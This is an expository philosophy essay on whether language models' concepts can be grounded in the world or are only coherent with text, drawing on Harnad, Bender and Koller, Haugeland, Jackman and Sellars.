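# Can Language Models' Concepts Be Grounded in the World, or Only Coherent with Other Text?

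## What would it mean for a model's concepts to be grounded, and why is it in doubt?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Grounding is whatever connects a word, or a state inside a brain or a computer, to the thing it is about. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have any such connection.

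Coherence is the fit of a system's statements, inferences or internal states with one another. For example, when asked about coconuts, a current model will output that they grow on palms, have a fibrous husk around the shell, float, and can injure someone when they fall. These statements fit together. The model will also output that a coconut dropped overboard may wash up on another island, which fits its statement that coconuts float.

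Coherence alone does not make a model's sentences refer to coconuts. Eighteenth-century chemists wrote coherently about phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but no such substance exists. A model trained on their books would write about phlogiston as coherently as it writes about coconuts. So something besides coherence must explain why "coconut" refers to a kind of fruit while "phlogiston" refers to nothing. People seem able to refer to coconuts because they have handled them or learned the word from someone who had. A model has never handled a coconut, and whether training on people's writing counts as learning the word from them is disputed. The question is whether a model's concepts have referential grounding, the relation by which a word or internal state is about a particular thing, kind or property in the world.

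### How a model learns, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" should get the highest probability. An algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers often repeat this over trillions of words. The procedure rewards the network for being right about the world only so far as that helps it predict text. Millière and Buckner warn, though, against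 concluding that the finished model only predicts tokens, because that would confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It turns each token into a vector, and each layer updates that vector using information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" takes in information from "class". An activation is the vector that a layer computes for a given input. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Distances in that space partly reflect similarity in meaning. The points for "country", "town" and "city" may lie close together, while those for "income",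 "payment" and "costs" form another cluster farther away.

Researchers have two main tools for finding out what activations do. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner use singular and plural subjects as an example. After "The keys to the cabinet" the verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers collect activations for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but the model might not use it. So researchers next erase only the information about number. Millière and Buckner report that this makes the model worse at matching verbs to their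 subjects, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

Researchers can use the same tools to examine a mistake. Suppose a model outputs a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe detects "plural" in the activation, and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some reason to think the model had misrepresented the subject. It is not conclusive because, as Millière and Buckner point out, probes and interventions cannot supply the standard by which a state counts as correct or incorrect. That standard has to come from a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. This example also concerns only a fact about a sentence. It is harder to test whether a model represents facts about coconuts, because almost any fact a researcher might look for has also left a pattern in what people write.

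### The dictionary and the octopus

The doubt is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in their own right. He was writing about classical artificial intelligence, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret such symbols, just as they can read a book, but Harnad held that this meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

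Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Someone trying to learn the language from it looks up one string of signs and finds another, looks those up in turn, and so on. For a person who already has a first language, the task is hard but perhaps not hopeless; Harnad grants that cryptologists do something similar with ancient languages by drawing on their knowledge of the world. But he argues that someone learning a *first* language from the dictionary alone would go from sign to sign forever without reaching what any of them meant. A footnote adds that the entire body of Chinese literature would not help either, a scenario close to the pretraining of language models three decades later.

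Harnad proposed grounding words in sensory experience. A learner who can already pick out horses and stripes by sight can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra on first seeing one. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones, so only a base of elementary words has to connect with experience directly. He expected neural networks to make those first connections, and counted freedom from the grounding problem among their strengths. But he had in mind networks that took in sensory images. A language model is a neural network pretrained on text, which Harnad thought could not supply grounding by itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named the revived problem after the vectors these models compute with. They note that vectors, unlike classical symbols, are not arbitrary, because patterns of word use shape them. Vectors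 therefore capture much more about how words relate to one another, but it is still not obvious how they would connect to the world.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the worry directly to language models. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that *e* can evoke. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. They argue that if the training data contain only the *e*'s, nothing in the data shows which *i* belongs to which *e*.

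Their thought experiment puts two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands connected by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot observe the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, because that only requires text that is "internally coherent". Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends building instructions. The octopus may have noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B used to send in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A finds the reply meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks and A begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

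The octopus story contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about reference, and the prediction has held up less well. It was that a system trained on form alone would fail a sensitive enough test. In December 2019 Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner report that models now converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, and a current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. A defender of the prediction can reply that today's chatbots have learned from more than form. It is harder for Bender and Koller to argue that the octopus had overheard too little, because they said the amount of text was irrelevant.

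On Bender and Koller's account, however good the octopus's messages were, it could not tell which of a coconut and a mango "coconut" refers to if it were shown both. They make a similar argument about a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without any inputs or outputs. If the model were then asked to run a program, they argue, it would need to know what the program does, which is not in the text. They concede that such code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have partial grounding. The concession seems to apply beyond Java, because ordinary writing contains many reports of what happened when somebody tried something.

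People wrote about coconuts because there were coconuts, so some causal path plainly runs from the fruit to a model trained on their text. The dispute is over whether this kind of path is enough to ground the model's concept. Williams discusses the suggestion that a model's internal states might correlate with the word "coconut", and the word with the presence of the fruit. The problem, according to Williams, is that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or made up, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is near.

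### Five senses of "grounding"

Part of the disagreement is verbal. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five notions going under the one word:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word's representation to representations of sight, sound and movement, as "football" might be tied to the feel of kicking. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports a wider definition from the later, published paper, which also covers direct contact between sensors and the world.
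- Relational grounding connects words to other words. Somebody learns "bachelor" by way of "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance by asking for a garbled remark again.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, had it through its medical rules, and a chatbot that looks up documents before answering has it too.

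Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding would let a learner with nothing but a dictionary get from words to their meanings. Linking the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog leaves open what makes the image an image of dogs. Linking it to a database only connects it to more symbols, and speakers must already have meanings before they can agree on a shared one. They allow one exception, for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may be nothing more than their role in inference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant notion.

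Not everyone agrees. Some philosophers think a concept needs only the right relations among uses, and they would reject the elimination at the start. Rhee, more mildly, accepts that relations between words are insufficient but objects to setting them aside as a separate topic, because any connection a text-trained model has to the world came through the traces that people's dealings with things have left in language. This seems right, and it means that researchers have to look for evidence in relational structure even if they hope to establish something else.

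### Coherence, correctness, grounding and understanding

Arguments about language models often confuse these properties. Coherence is how well statements fit with each other. Phlogiston chemists had a largely coherent theory, even though phlogiston does not exist. When researchers check whether a model applies a concept in the same way across related tasks, they are measuring coherence in its behaviour, which is called self-consistency.

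A statement can be true without being grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention words that ants happen to trace in sand. If ants traced "coconuts float", a passer-by would read a true statement, but the marks would not have been about anything until somebody read them. A false statement can also be grounded. Someone who says that coconuts sink is wrong *about coconuts*, which is possible only if the word refers to them. So a model's factual errors are weak evidence against grounding, and high scores on a factual test are weak evidence for it.

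Understanding requires more than grounding, and there is less agreement about what else it requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges as a standard example of states that are about something, yet hardly anyone would say that such a neuron understands edges. They state explicitly that their argument does not address whether models understand anything or have mental properties. Harnad likewise acknowledged that even if a system passed all his tests, there would be no guarantee that he had captured subjective meaning. The octopus story blurs the distinction between grounding and understanding, because Bender and Koller build communicative intent into meaning and then define understanding as recovering that intent. Williams notes that, strictly, their question is about understanding, and that a parallel but different question arises about internal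 states. The relevant question here is the one about internal states. A model could have grounded concepts without having a mind, and whether its concepts are grounded does not settle whether it is conscious.

### Which part of the system is grounded?

"The model" can mean an activation, a sentence in the output, or a whole system that includes search engines and other tools, and these can be about different things. A printed encyclopedia contains sentences about coconuts, even though a book has no internal states to speak of. Similarly, a model's sentences might refer to things in the world because of the conventions of English, while its activations track only patterns in text. Evidence from probes bears on activations, and arguments from the history of a word bear mainly on sentences, so two people who seem to disagree about "the model" may be discussing different objects.

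The whole system matters because tools can supply what the network lacks. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding program that calls the model, runs tools and feeds back the results. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two systems that produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." In one, the figure comes from a calibrated assay, with logs and reference standards that can expose an error. In the other, a model working from text alone produces the figure because numbers like that are usual in reports of that kind. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the system with the assay can find out if the figure is wrong. Reynolds distinguishes having content from being able to detect and repair a new error, and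 attributes the ability to correct errors to the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers.

"Trained only on text" is a less accurate description of language models than it once was. It fits the pretraining of many models, but developers then train them further on sample conversations and people's rankings of rival answers. They also reward the models for correct answers that a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. Many models learn from images as well. In a blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and are more often part of tool-using systems. Their case for grounding rests largely on what happens after pretraining. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, so their octopus thought experiment describes a freshly pretrained network better than the product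 people use.

It is less clear how much difference the additions make. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it receives feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete", and they think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument. But the feedback mostly arrives as more text for the model to process, and it changes the model's weights only if developers train it further on records of such episodes. As of October 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested whether acting in this way changes a model's internal representations at all.

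## What did Haugeland think it takes for thought to answer to the world?

Suppose an agent tries to open a deleted file and fails. Whether that failure helps to ground its use of "file" depends on what it takes for a concept to answer to the thing it is about, rather than merely change when something happens. The American philosopher John Haugeland worked on this problem for much of his career. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he asked how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things, one "that depends on those things themselves".

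Haugeland thought that asking how thought can answer to the world amounted to asking how anything can be about anything. If a thought about coconuts had no way to fail, saying that it had succeeded would mean nothing. The failure also has to depend on the coconuts themselves, because a thought can conflict with other thoughts, or with what the neighbours think, without being wrong about coconuts.

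Haugeland thought that for thought to answer to the world, it requires skills, standards and a kind of commitment that he believed no computer could have. Parts of his answer concern understanding and responsibility more than reference, and one can accept some parts without the others.

### Original and derivative intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, and the term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

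Haugeland called intentionality derivative if it comes from something else that has it. The ink on a map of Paris is about Paris because mapmakers and travellers use it that way. Intentionality that does not come from elsewhere is original. In these terms, Harnad held that the symbols in a computer program have only derivative intentionality.

Something with only derivative intentionality can still represent the world rightly or wrongly. A map of Paris, for example, is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none. So if a model's states had only derivative intentionality, they might still refer to things, but someone would have to explain how the people who conferred it got their own intentionality. Haugeland said he drew the distinction because philosophers had long assumed that only mental phenomena could have original intentionality, and he wanted to see whether anyone could defend that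 assumption. Some philosophers deny that anything, including people, has original intentionality.

Haugeland opens *Authentic intentionality* (2002) by observing that thinking presupposes intentionality, so if thinking is computation, that computation presupposes it too. Calling the mind a kind of computer therefore doesn't explain where its intentionality comes from, and something else has to explain it.

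### Two kinds of skill and an excluded zone

Haugeland gives his fullest explanation in "Truth and Rule Following", an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998). His main example is chess. Jackman quotes the essay at length in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* before criticising it.

A chess player needs what Haugeland called mundane skills, such as the abilities to recognise the pieces, move them, tell a diagonal from a straight line and see that a king is in check. The player also needs constitutive skills, which are abilities to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the constitutive standards of chess. A constitutive standard is one that a thing must meet to count as an object of a given domain at all. A piece is a rook because of how it moves and captures, whatever its shape or material. Lemelin (2025) points out in *Haugeland’s understanding* that bottle caps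 can serve as pieces if the players use them consistently.

Each kind of skill depends on the other. A person must be able to recognise the rook to tell whether it has moved legally, and there would be no rooks to recognise if chess had no standards.

A player need not be able to state the standards. In *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, an essay influenced by Haugeland, Huemer (2020) notes that people speak a language competently without having studied its grammar and can learn many games just by watching. If Huemer is right, a researcher looking for a constitutive standard in a brain or a network should not expect to find it stored as a sentence. Better evidence would be that the system reliably treats cases that meet the standard differently from cases that violate it.

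The standards matter because of what they forbid. Haugeland distinguished what is conceivable in a domain from what is possible in it. A rook moving diagonally is conceivable, because any player could see it happen, but it is not possible as a move in chess. Suppose C is the set of all the combinations of findings that people's mundane skills would let them recognise, and P is the set of combinations that the standards allow. Haugeland's "excluded zone" is C \ P, the combinations that people could recognise but that the standards rule out. He set two conditions:

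- C \ P must contain something. If C and P were the same, the standards would forbid nothing that anyone could notice, and no finding could count against any other.
- Nothing that actually happens may fall in C \ P. If things keep turning up there, the standards do not fit the world.

Whether the second condition holds is an empirical matter, so people who adopt a set of standards take a risk. Haugeland's favourite example was science. Scientists have experimental skills that could yield many different results, but their laws are compatible with only some of them. He thought astrology lacked credibility because astrologers do not "stick their necks out" in this way.

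People made up the standards of chess, but chemists and farmers have to find standards that work for things they did not invent. Haugeland acknowledged this difference, and described finding a playable "game" as an achievement that is partly a discovery about the world.

### A deer that turns out to be a cow

Jackman illustrates the account with someone who tends to mistake distant cows for deer. Both deer and distant cows prompt this person to say "deer", so a theory that explains the word's meaning by what prompts its use needs some reason not to conclude that the person means "deer or cow at a distance" and never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Many have replied that some uses of a word count more than others in fixing its meaning. Jackman reports a growing consensus that such theories cannot make sense of certain errors that people seem able to make.

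Haugeland's account applies when the person takes a second look. At dusk they see an animal by a fence and judge that it is a deer, then walk up to it and judge that it is a cow. According to Haugeland, no two findings of mundane skills are incompatible in themselves. In a fairy tale, the animal could have been a deer at six o'clock and a cow at five past. The two judgements conflict only given the standard that deer do not turn into cows. That standard puts the combination in the excluded zone, so something must be wrong.

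The standard does not settle which judgement is wrong. But suppose the person sees an udder, hears the animal moo and finds a farmer's tag in its ear. Given what else the person believes about deer and cows, these findings all fit "cow" and count against "deer". Haugeland says they "gang up on" the isolated finding. The person can now say that the first judgement was a mistake about that animal, which they could not say if "deer" meant "deer or cow at a distance".

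The weight of findings depends on whether different skills produce them, not only on how many there are. Ten glances from the same spot at dusk would give ten findings of "deer" against one of "cow", and the animal would still be a cow. Bad light could explain all ten glances, but it could not explain the udder, the moo and the tag together, because different skills detect them. The person might also resolve the conflict by supposing that there were two animals, a deer that ran off and a cow that wandered up. A single standard does very little without many others, so ruling this out would take both more findings, such as tracks in the mud, and more standards, such as that animals leave tracks when they walk across mud.

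A creature with only mundane skills could not get this far. Jackman mentions a frog that eats any small object that flies past. If it swallows a pellet, an observer may call this a mistake, but the frog has no standard that this violates. Haugeland thought theories of intentionality based on natural science tend to focus on creatures like this and then have trouble explaining error.

### Why agreement is not enough, and coherence is not either

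Other people might have corrected the person by the fence sooner. Some philosophers conclude that misusing a word is just using it differently from one's community. Haugeland accepted something like this for greetings and dance steps. If everyone took touching elbows to be the proper greeting, it would be, so the whole community cannot be wrong about greetings.

But a whole community can be wrong about deer, or about burning. The phlogiston chemists largely agreed with one another and were still wrong. Haugeland saw a "fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. This argument is strong, and it would also apply to the suggestion that a language model uses "deer" correctly simply because it uses the word as most writers do.

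Coherence plays a larger part in Haugeland's account than agreement does. The clash between "deer" and "cow" is a failure of coherence, and a constitutive skill is largely the ability to notice such failures. Without it, nobody could discover a mistake. But on this account, coherence makes thought answer to things only when it has to include findings that the thinker does not control. A novelist can keep a story about phlogiston coherent because she makes up every finding in it, whereas a chemist who weighs a piece of metal before and after burning it cannot choose what the scales show.

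Haugeland thought such findings could come from practical skills as well as beliefs. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he objected to treating people as essentially thinking things, a habit he found even in philosophers who reject the separation of mind and body. He argued that knowing how to knit or ride a bicycle does not consist of beliefs, yet it is still tested against the world, because attempts succeed or fail. He also thought that language and such skills could not be what they are without each other.

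### Existential commitment

The person by the fence could easily remove the conflict by deciding that deer sometimes turn into cows at dusk. The two judgements would then be compatible, and neither would be a mistake. But if people revise their skills or standards this casually, Haugeland wrote, "nothing is seriously excluded" and testing is a farce. So both mundane and constitutive skills have to be resilient, meaning that people must not abandon them at the first sign of trouble.

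Too much resilience would be just as bad. Someone who threw out every finding that conflicted with a standard would never let anything count against it. Haugeland calls the attitude between these extremes existential commitment. Committed people insist that things accord with the standards. If things appear not to, they try to find out what went wrong and fix it. If they keep failing, they give up the "game".

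The end of phlogiston theory is a fair example. Metals gain weight when they burn, although chemists thought they were losing phlogiston. Some chemists tried to save the theory by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight. Eventually chemists gave up the framework and explained burning by oxygen. Giving it up at the first surprising measurement would have been hasty, since measurements are often wrong.

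Haugeland associated the two sides of this attitude with two kinds of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility is "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree. He thought it drives most research, including what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called problem-solving. The more profound kind is a readiness to face the possibility that the whole framework must be given up. Haugeland compared this to Kuhn's account of scientific crises and to what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called authenticity. This readiness is personally risky because a scientist's identity may depend on the discipline they would have to abandon.

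It is less obvious why the more profound kind of responsibility should be necessary for thinking about anything at all. The best reason seems to be that people who resolved conflicts only within a framework, and would never leave it, would not be answering to the world about whether the framework itself was any good. Haugeland made the requirement easier to accept by saying that this responsibility is a prerequisite "at least sometimes and in some people", so a farmer who has never questioned the standards for cows can presumably still think about cows.

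### Why Haugeland thought computers could not do this

In a 1979 essay on understanding natural language, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was cautious about whether this would last, saying that machines "at present" had no personality and so nothing could really matter to them. By 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility.

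Haugeland argued to Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they receive. A computer can run a high-priority program that blocks another, but it cannot refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. Haugeland rejected as "absurd, and even vile" the idea that people who refuse an order on grounds of conscience are only obeying a higher-priority rule of their own. He thought that distinguishing what one ought to do from what one has been told to do was a matter of deciding who one is.

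This is weak as an argument about computers, and Haugeland himself gave the best objection to it. Earlier in the same interview he discussed John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. Searle concluded that a computer running such rules would not understand Chinese either. Haugeland replied that the man corresponds to the processor, and nobody had suggested that the processor would understand. The question was whether the whole system would. By the same reasoning, it should not matter that the processor cannot refuse to execute its code, since people can refuse orders even though their neurons cannot refuse to fire.

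The rest of Haugeland's account contains a better argument. If taking responsibility for an outcome requires that the outcome matter to you, then anyone who thinks a computer could be responsible must explain how anything could matter to it. This shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that such an explanation is impossible.

### Can the standards themselves be wrong?

Jackman agrees with Haugeland that an account of error needs general standards as well as skills of recognition. But he objects that Haugeland lets standards correct findings and never lets findings show that a standard is false. When findings conflict with a standard, Haugeland says that the findings are incompatible with one another and that the standard only reveals this. People can modify a standard, but Haugeland says that doing so changes "the game itself", so a standard may turn out to be unworkable without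 ever having been mistaken.

Jackman tests this on an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that everything people have ever called a cat turned out to be a robot. By present standards, a cat must be an animal. Jackman argues that, on Haugeland's view, the discovery would show that there had never been any cats. Jackman finds it much more natural to say that there were cats all along and that people had been wrong to think they were animals.

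The same problem arises in the history of science. Haugeland accepted that Aristotle's followers and Galileo's dealt with different objects because they had different standards. But the Aristotelian framework failed, and Jackman infers that, on Haugeland's account, the Aristotelians were talking about an elaborate fantasy rather than this world. It would be better to say they were talking about falling stones and had some false views about them.

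Jackman seems to be right about the cats and the stones. Haugeland's description does fit phlogiston, since chemists concluded that it did not exist, not that it was really oxygen. An adequate account has to allow for both outcomes, and we can't tell from Haugeland's conditions which to expect. Jackman would let findings correct both kinds of skill. This need not make testing a farce, as long as people are much more reluctant to give up general standards than single findings.

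Jackman's objection also applies to tests of consistency. Haugeland, following Donald Davidson, held that a state must fit rationally with others to count as a belief at all. Jackman points out that almost everybody has some inconsistent beliefs, so a standard that denied beliefs to a language model for being inconsistent would deny them to people too. Inconsistency in a model's use of "deer" is therefore evidence that it makes mistakes, and only very widespread inconsistency would suggest that it has no concept of deer.

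### Whose commitment, and does it take a person?

Haugeland regarded existential commitment as fundamentally an individual matter. Some philosophers who otherwise follow him think it has to be joint, because the objective world is shared. On this view, someone can take responsibility for their understanding of the world only if others can hold them responsible for it, through attitudes such as trust, gratitude and resentment. Huemer similarly argues that following a rule requires people to keep adjusting their behaviour to that of others in their community.

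The community can still be wrong, because the world may fail to conform to a standard that people have committed themselves to together. But if a group can hold the commitment, a model would not need one of its own. The commitment could belong to the laboratory that calibrates an instrument and checks the model's reports against it, which would fit Reynolds's view of error correction. It is doubtful that this would make the model a party to the commitment, because developers can retrain a model that makes mistakes, but that is not the same as resenting what it did.

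A different challenge comes from computational neuroscience. On this view, representing objects does require standards, but ordinary brain processes may supply them. Sensory systems evolved and developed in environments with a certain statistical structure, and the standards may reflect that structure. A defender of Haugeland will object that expecting something is not the same as being committed to it. The reply is that only an especially elaborate kind of representing requires explicit, self-conscious commitment.

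If this is right, learning statistics doesn't prevent language models from having standards. But a text-trained model learns from sentences, while a brain learns from light and sound that come from the things around it, so any standards the model acquired might only be standards for what people write.

It is also unclear when a learned regularity amounts to a standard. Someone who has seen only white swans will be surprised by a black one, but will accept that swans can be black. If a deer seems to turn into a cow, the same person will look for another explanation. Statistical learning can explain why one expectation is stronger than the other. Haugeland would probably have said that commitment is more than a very strong expectation, because committed people treat a violation as something they have to put right.

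### What followers of Haugeland say about AI

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing influenced by Haugeland, drew a related distinction between "reckoning" and "judgment" in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel, including the statistical calculation in machine learning. Judgment is deliberation by someone who holds their representations accountable to the world and cares whether they are right. Smith thought that the AI systems of the time were capable only of reckoning. His notion of judgment combines the ability to distinguish how things are from how one has represented them, which observers can look for, with a concern for being right, which is much harder to observe.

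Lemelin applies Haugeland's 1979 essay to current language models. The essay describes four ways in which making sense of language depends on some larger whole, and Lemelin thinks that language models now cope with three of them:

- A sceptic can tell whether an unfamiliar system is playing chess by translating its outputs into moves and playing against it. The moves have to make sense together, and a model's side of a conversation passes the same kind of test.
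- Understanding a sentence may require any piece of common sense. Haugeland's example was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT worked out that the raincoat was wet, and not the bathtub. Lemelin adds that researchers now accept that models have overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from ambiguities of this kind.
- Some passages make sense only in the light of a whole situation. A reader of a mystery novel has to work out which details matter by anticipating how the plot might turn out.

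Haugeland called the remaining holism existential holism, which concerns the reader. He argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, folly or achievement, and that only such a being can really read. Lemelin connects this with Haugeland's later writing on responsibility and concludes that because language models do not care, they do not understand.

Lemelin argues that caring changes what it is to interpret a sentence, so a model that lacks it does not already have most of what understanding takes. He adapts a distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what human perception is, rather than being added to the perception that people share with other animals. Even if a model and a person give the same answers, Lemelin denies that they both understand by different means, in the way that an aeroplane and a bird both fly.

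This makes Lemelin's position hard to test. If the same answers do not count as the same ability, no answer a model could produce would count against him. He may not regard this as a defect, since he is proposing a condition for understanding to be possible. But his position does not risk refutation in the way Haugeland admired in science. The closest he comes to evidence is what he calls the "demonstrated indifference" of models to the stakes of what they produce, for which he cites a mother's lawsuit over a chatbot and her son's suicide. The case shows that a chatbot's output may be connected with terrible harm, but not that entities are unavailable to the model, which is how Lemelin explains the indifference.

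Haugeland's conclusion is mainly about understanding. It applies to reference only if a system has to care about things before its words can be about them. The map of Paris suggests that derivative intentionality doesn't require this, since the map is about Paris without caring about it.

### What the account would require of a model

Researchers can test for mundane skills fairly directly, for example by checking whether a model can tell deer from cows. A text-trained model would have to do this from descriptions, and a model with a camera would also have to do it from images. Descriptions are a poor substitute for seeing the animals because a person has already done the looking. A model that receives only reports has no observations of its own to check them against.

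To test for a constitutive skill, researchers could give a model two reports, one of a deer by the fence at six o'clock and one of a cow in the same place five minutes later. The model should treat the reports as incompatible if they describe the same animal, but not if they describe two. It should also be able to write a fairy tale in which the deer becomes a cow, because a combination that the standard rules out must still be conceivable. Success would show that the model applies the standard that a deer can't become a cow, but not whether it learned this from facts about animals reflected in its training text or only from the way people write about them.

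Researchers would need a series of tests to assess resilience. They could vary how many reports support "cow" and whether the reports come from independent sources. A model is not resilient if it gives up a well-supported answer because a user disapproves, or if it drops the standard to accommodate a single odd report. To test whether a model is ready to give up a framework, researchers could invent a chemistry with false principles and supply results that repeatedly violate them. The model should first look for faulty measurements and later question the principles. The chemistry would have to be invented because a model has already read that chemists abandoned phlogiston. Researchers could also intervene on the activations that seem to register a conflict and check whether the model then stops revising its answers.

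None of these tests would show whether the conflict matters to the model. Huemer argues that an outside observer cannot establish whether someone is following a rule or only behaving regularly, and the same is true of commitment. A model could look for errors, correct them and eventually abandon a bad theory, and Lemelin could still say that it did not care. But people who do not care about deer, and would never bother to correct a mistake about them, still refer to deer when they use the word.

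## Could the right relations among uses be enough?

If people can refer to deer without caring about them, reference may need less than Haugeland supposed. Some philosophers think a word needs only the right relations to other words and to what people do. That would suit a model trained on text, because it learns relations among words very well. But this proposal is easy to confuse with two others that also rely on coherence:

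- On a coherence theory of truth, a statement is true if and only if it fits with some specified set of statements.
- On a coherence theory of justification, people have good reason to believe something if it fits with the rest of what they believe.
- On conceptual role semantics, a concept's content is its role among other concepts. Inferentialism is the version on which the role that matters is the concept's role in correct inferences.

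Someone could accept conceptual role semantics and reject the other two. They could think that "coconut" gets its meaning from its links to "palm", "husk" and "float", but that the coconuts themselves determine whether "coconuts float" is true.

### Coherence as truth and as evidence

Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that coherence theorists cannot say which set of statements is the right one without appealing to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates the objection with "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", which fits with one set of statements, while "Jane Austen died in her bed" fits with another. Coherence theorists can reply that nobody believes the set in which she was hanged, and that truth is coherence with what people believe. This reply is hard to extend to a language model. Its training text includes novels, hoaxes and rival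 theories, so a coherence theorist would have to say which sentences count. If the answer is the sentences that the model believes, this presupposes that the model has beliefs, and so that its states already have content.

The theory is also hard to reconcile with truths that nobody can know. Austen either wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, but no set of human beliefs settles which. Coherence theorists can deny that there is any such truth, but that seems hard to accept.

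Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence, because otherwise a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match the facts. Nicholas Rescher answered that a good test can be fallible. A high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, but it isn't what having a fever consists in. Similarly, a model's self-consistency might be decent evidence that its answers are true, without making them true or making them about things in the world.

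### Sellars and Brandom on moves in a game

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars compared using a language to playing a game, in essays from 1949 and 1954 that Brandom excerpts in *Passages from “Language, Rules, and Behavior”*. Asserting "That is a coconut" puts a speaker in a position in the game. Sellars distinguished three kinds of learned transition:

- A move goes from one position to another, as when the speaker infers "That will float".
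- A language entry transition goes from something outside the game to a position in it, as when someone sees a coconut and says what it is.
- A language departure transition goes from a position to something outside the game, as when someone concludes "I'll pick it up" and does so.

Sellars wrote in 1949 that a word's linguistic meaning is "entirely constituted by the rules of its use", but in the same essay he accepted that a meaningful language must connect with its environment. He thought this connection came from conditioning, not rules. On his account, a child learns to respond to "blue" much as a dog learns to respond to "bone", but for the child the word also acquires a role in a system of inferences. The quotation alone therefore seems to give more support to the idea that models can learn meaning from text than the whole essay does.

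A parrot that squawks "red" at red things makes an entry transition from the world into language, but no moves within language. A text-trained model is more like the reverse, because it makes many moves within language but has no transitions into it from the world or out of it to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) accordingly argues that even inferentialism must ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

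Sellars had an answer to the further objection that a model has never learned any rules. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would first need another language in which to understand them, and so on without end. He concluded that behaviour can occur because of a pattern without anyone having the pattern in mind. For example, each wiggle of a bee's dance occurs because of its place in the dance, since natural selection favoured bees whose wiring produced the whole dance. Sellars thought learning was like evolution in this respect. So a model could make inferences because they fit a pattern, although it would remain unclear whether training had favoured the pattern because it was correct or only because it was common.

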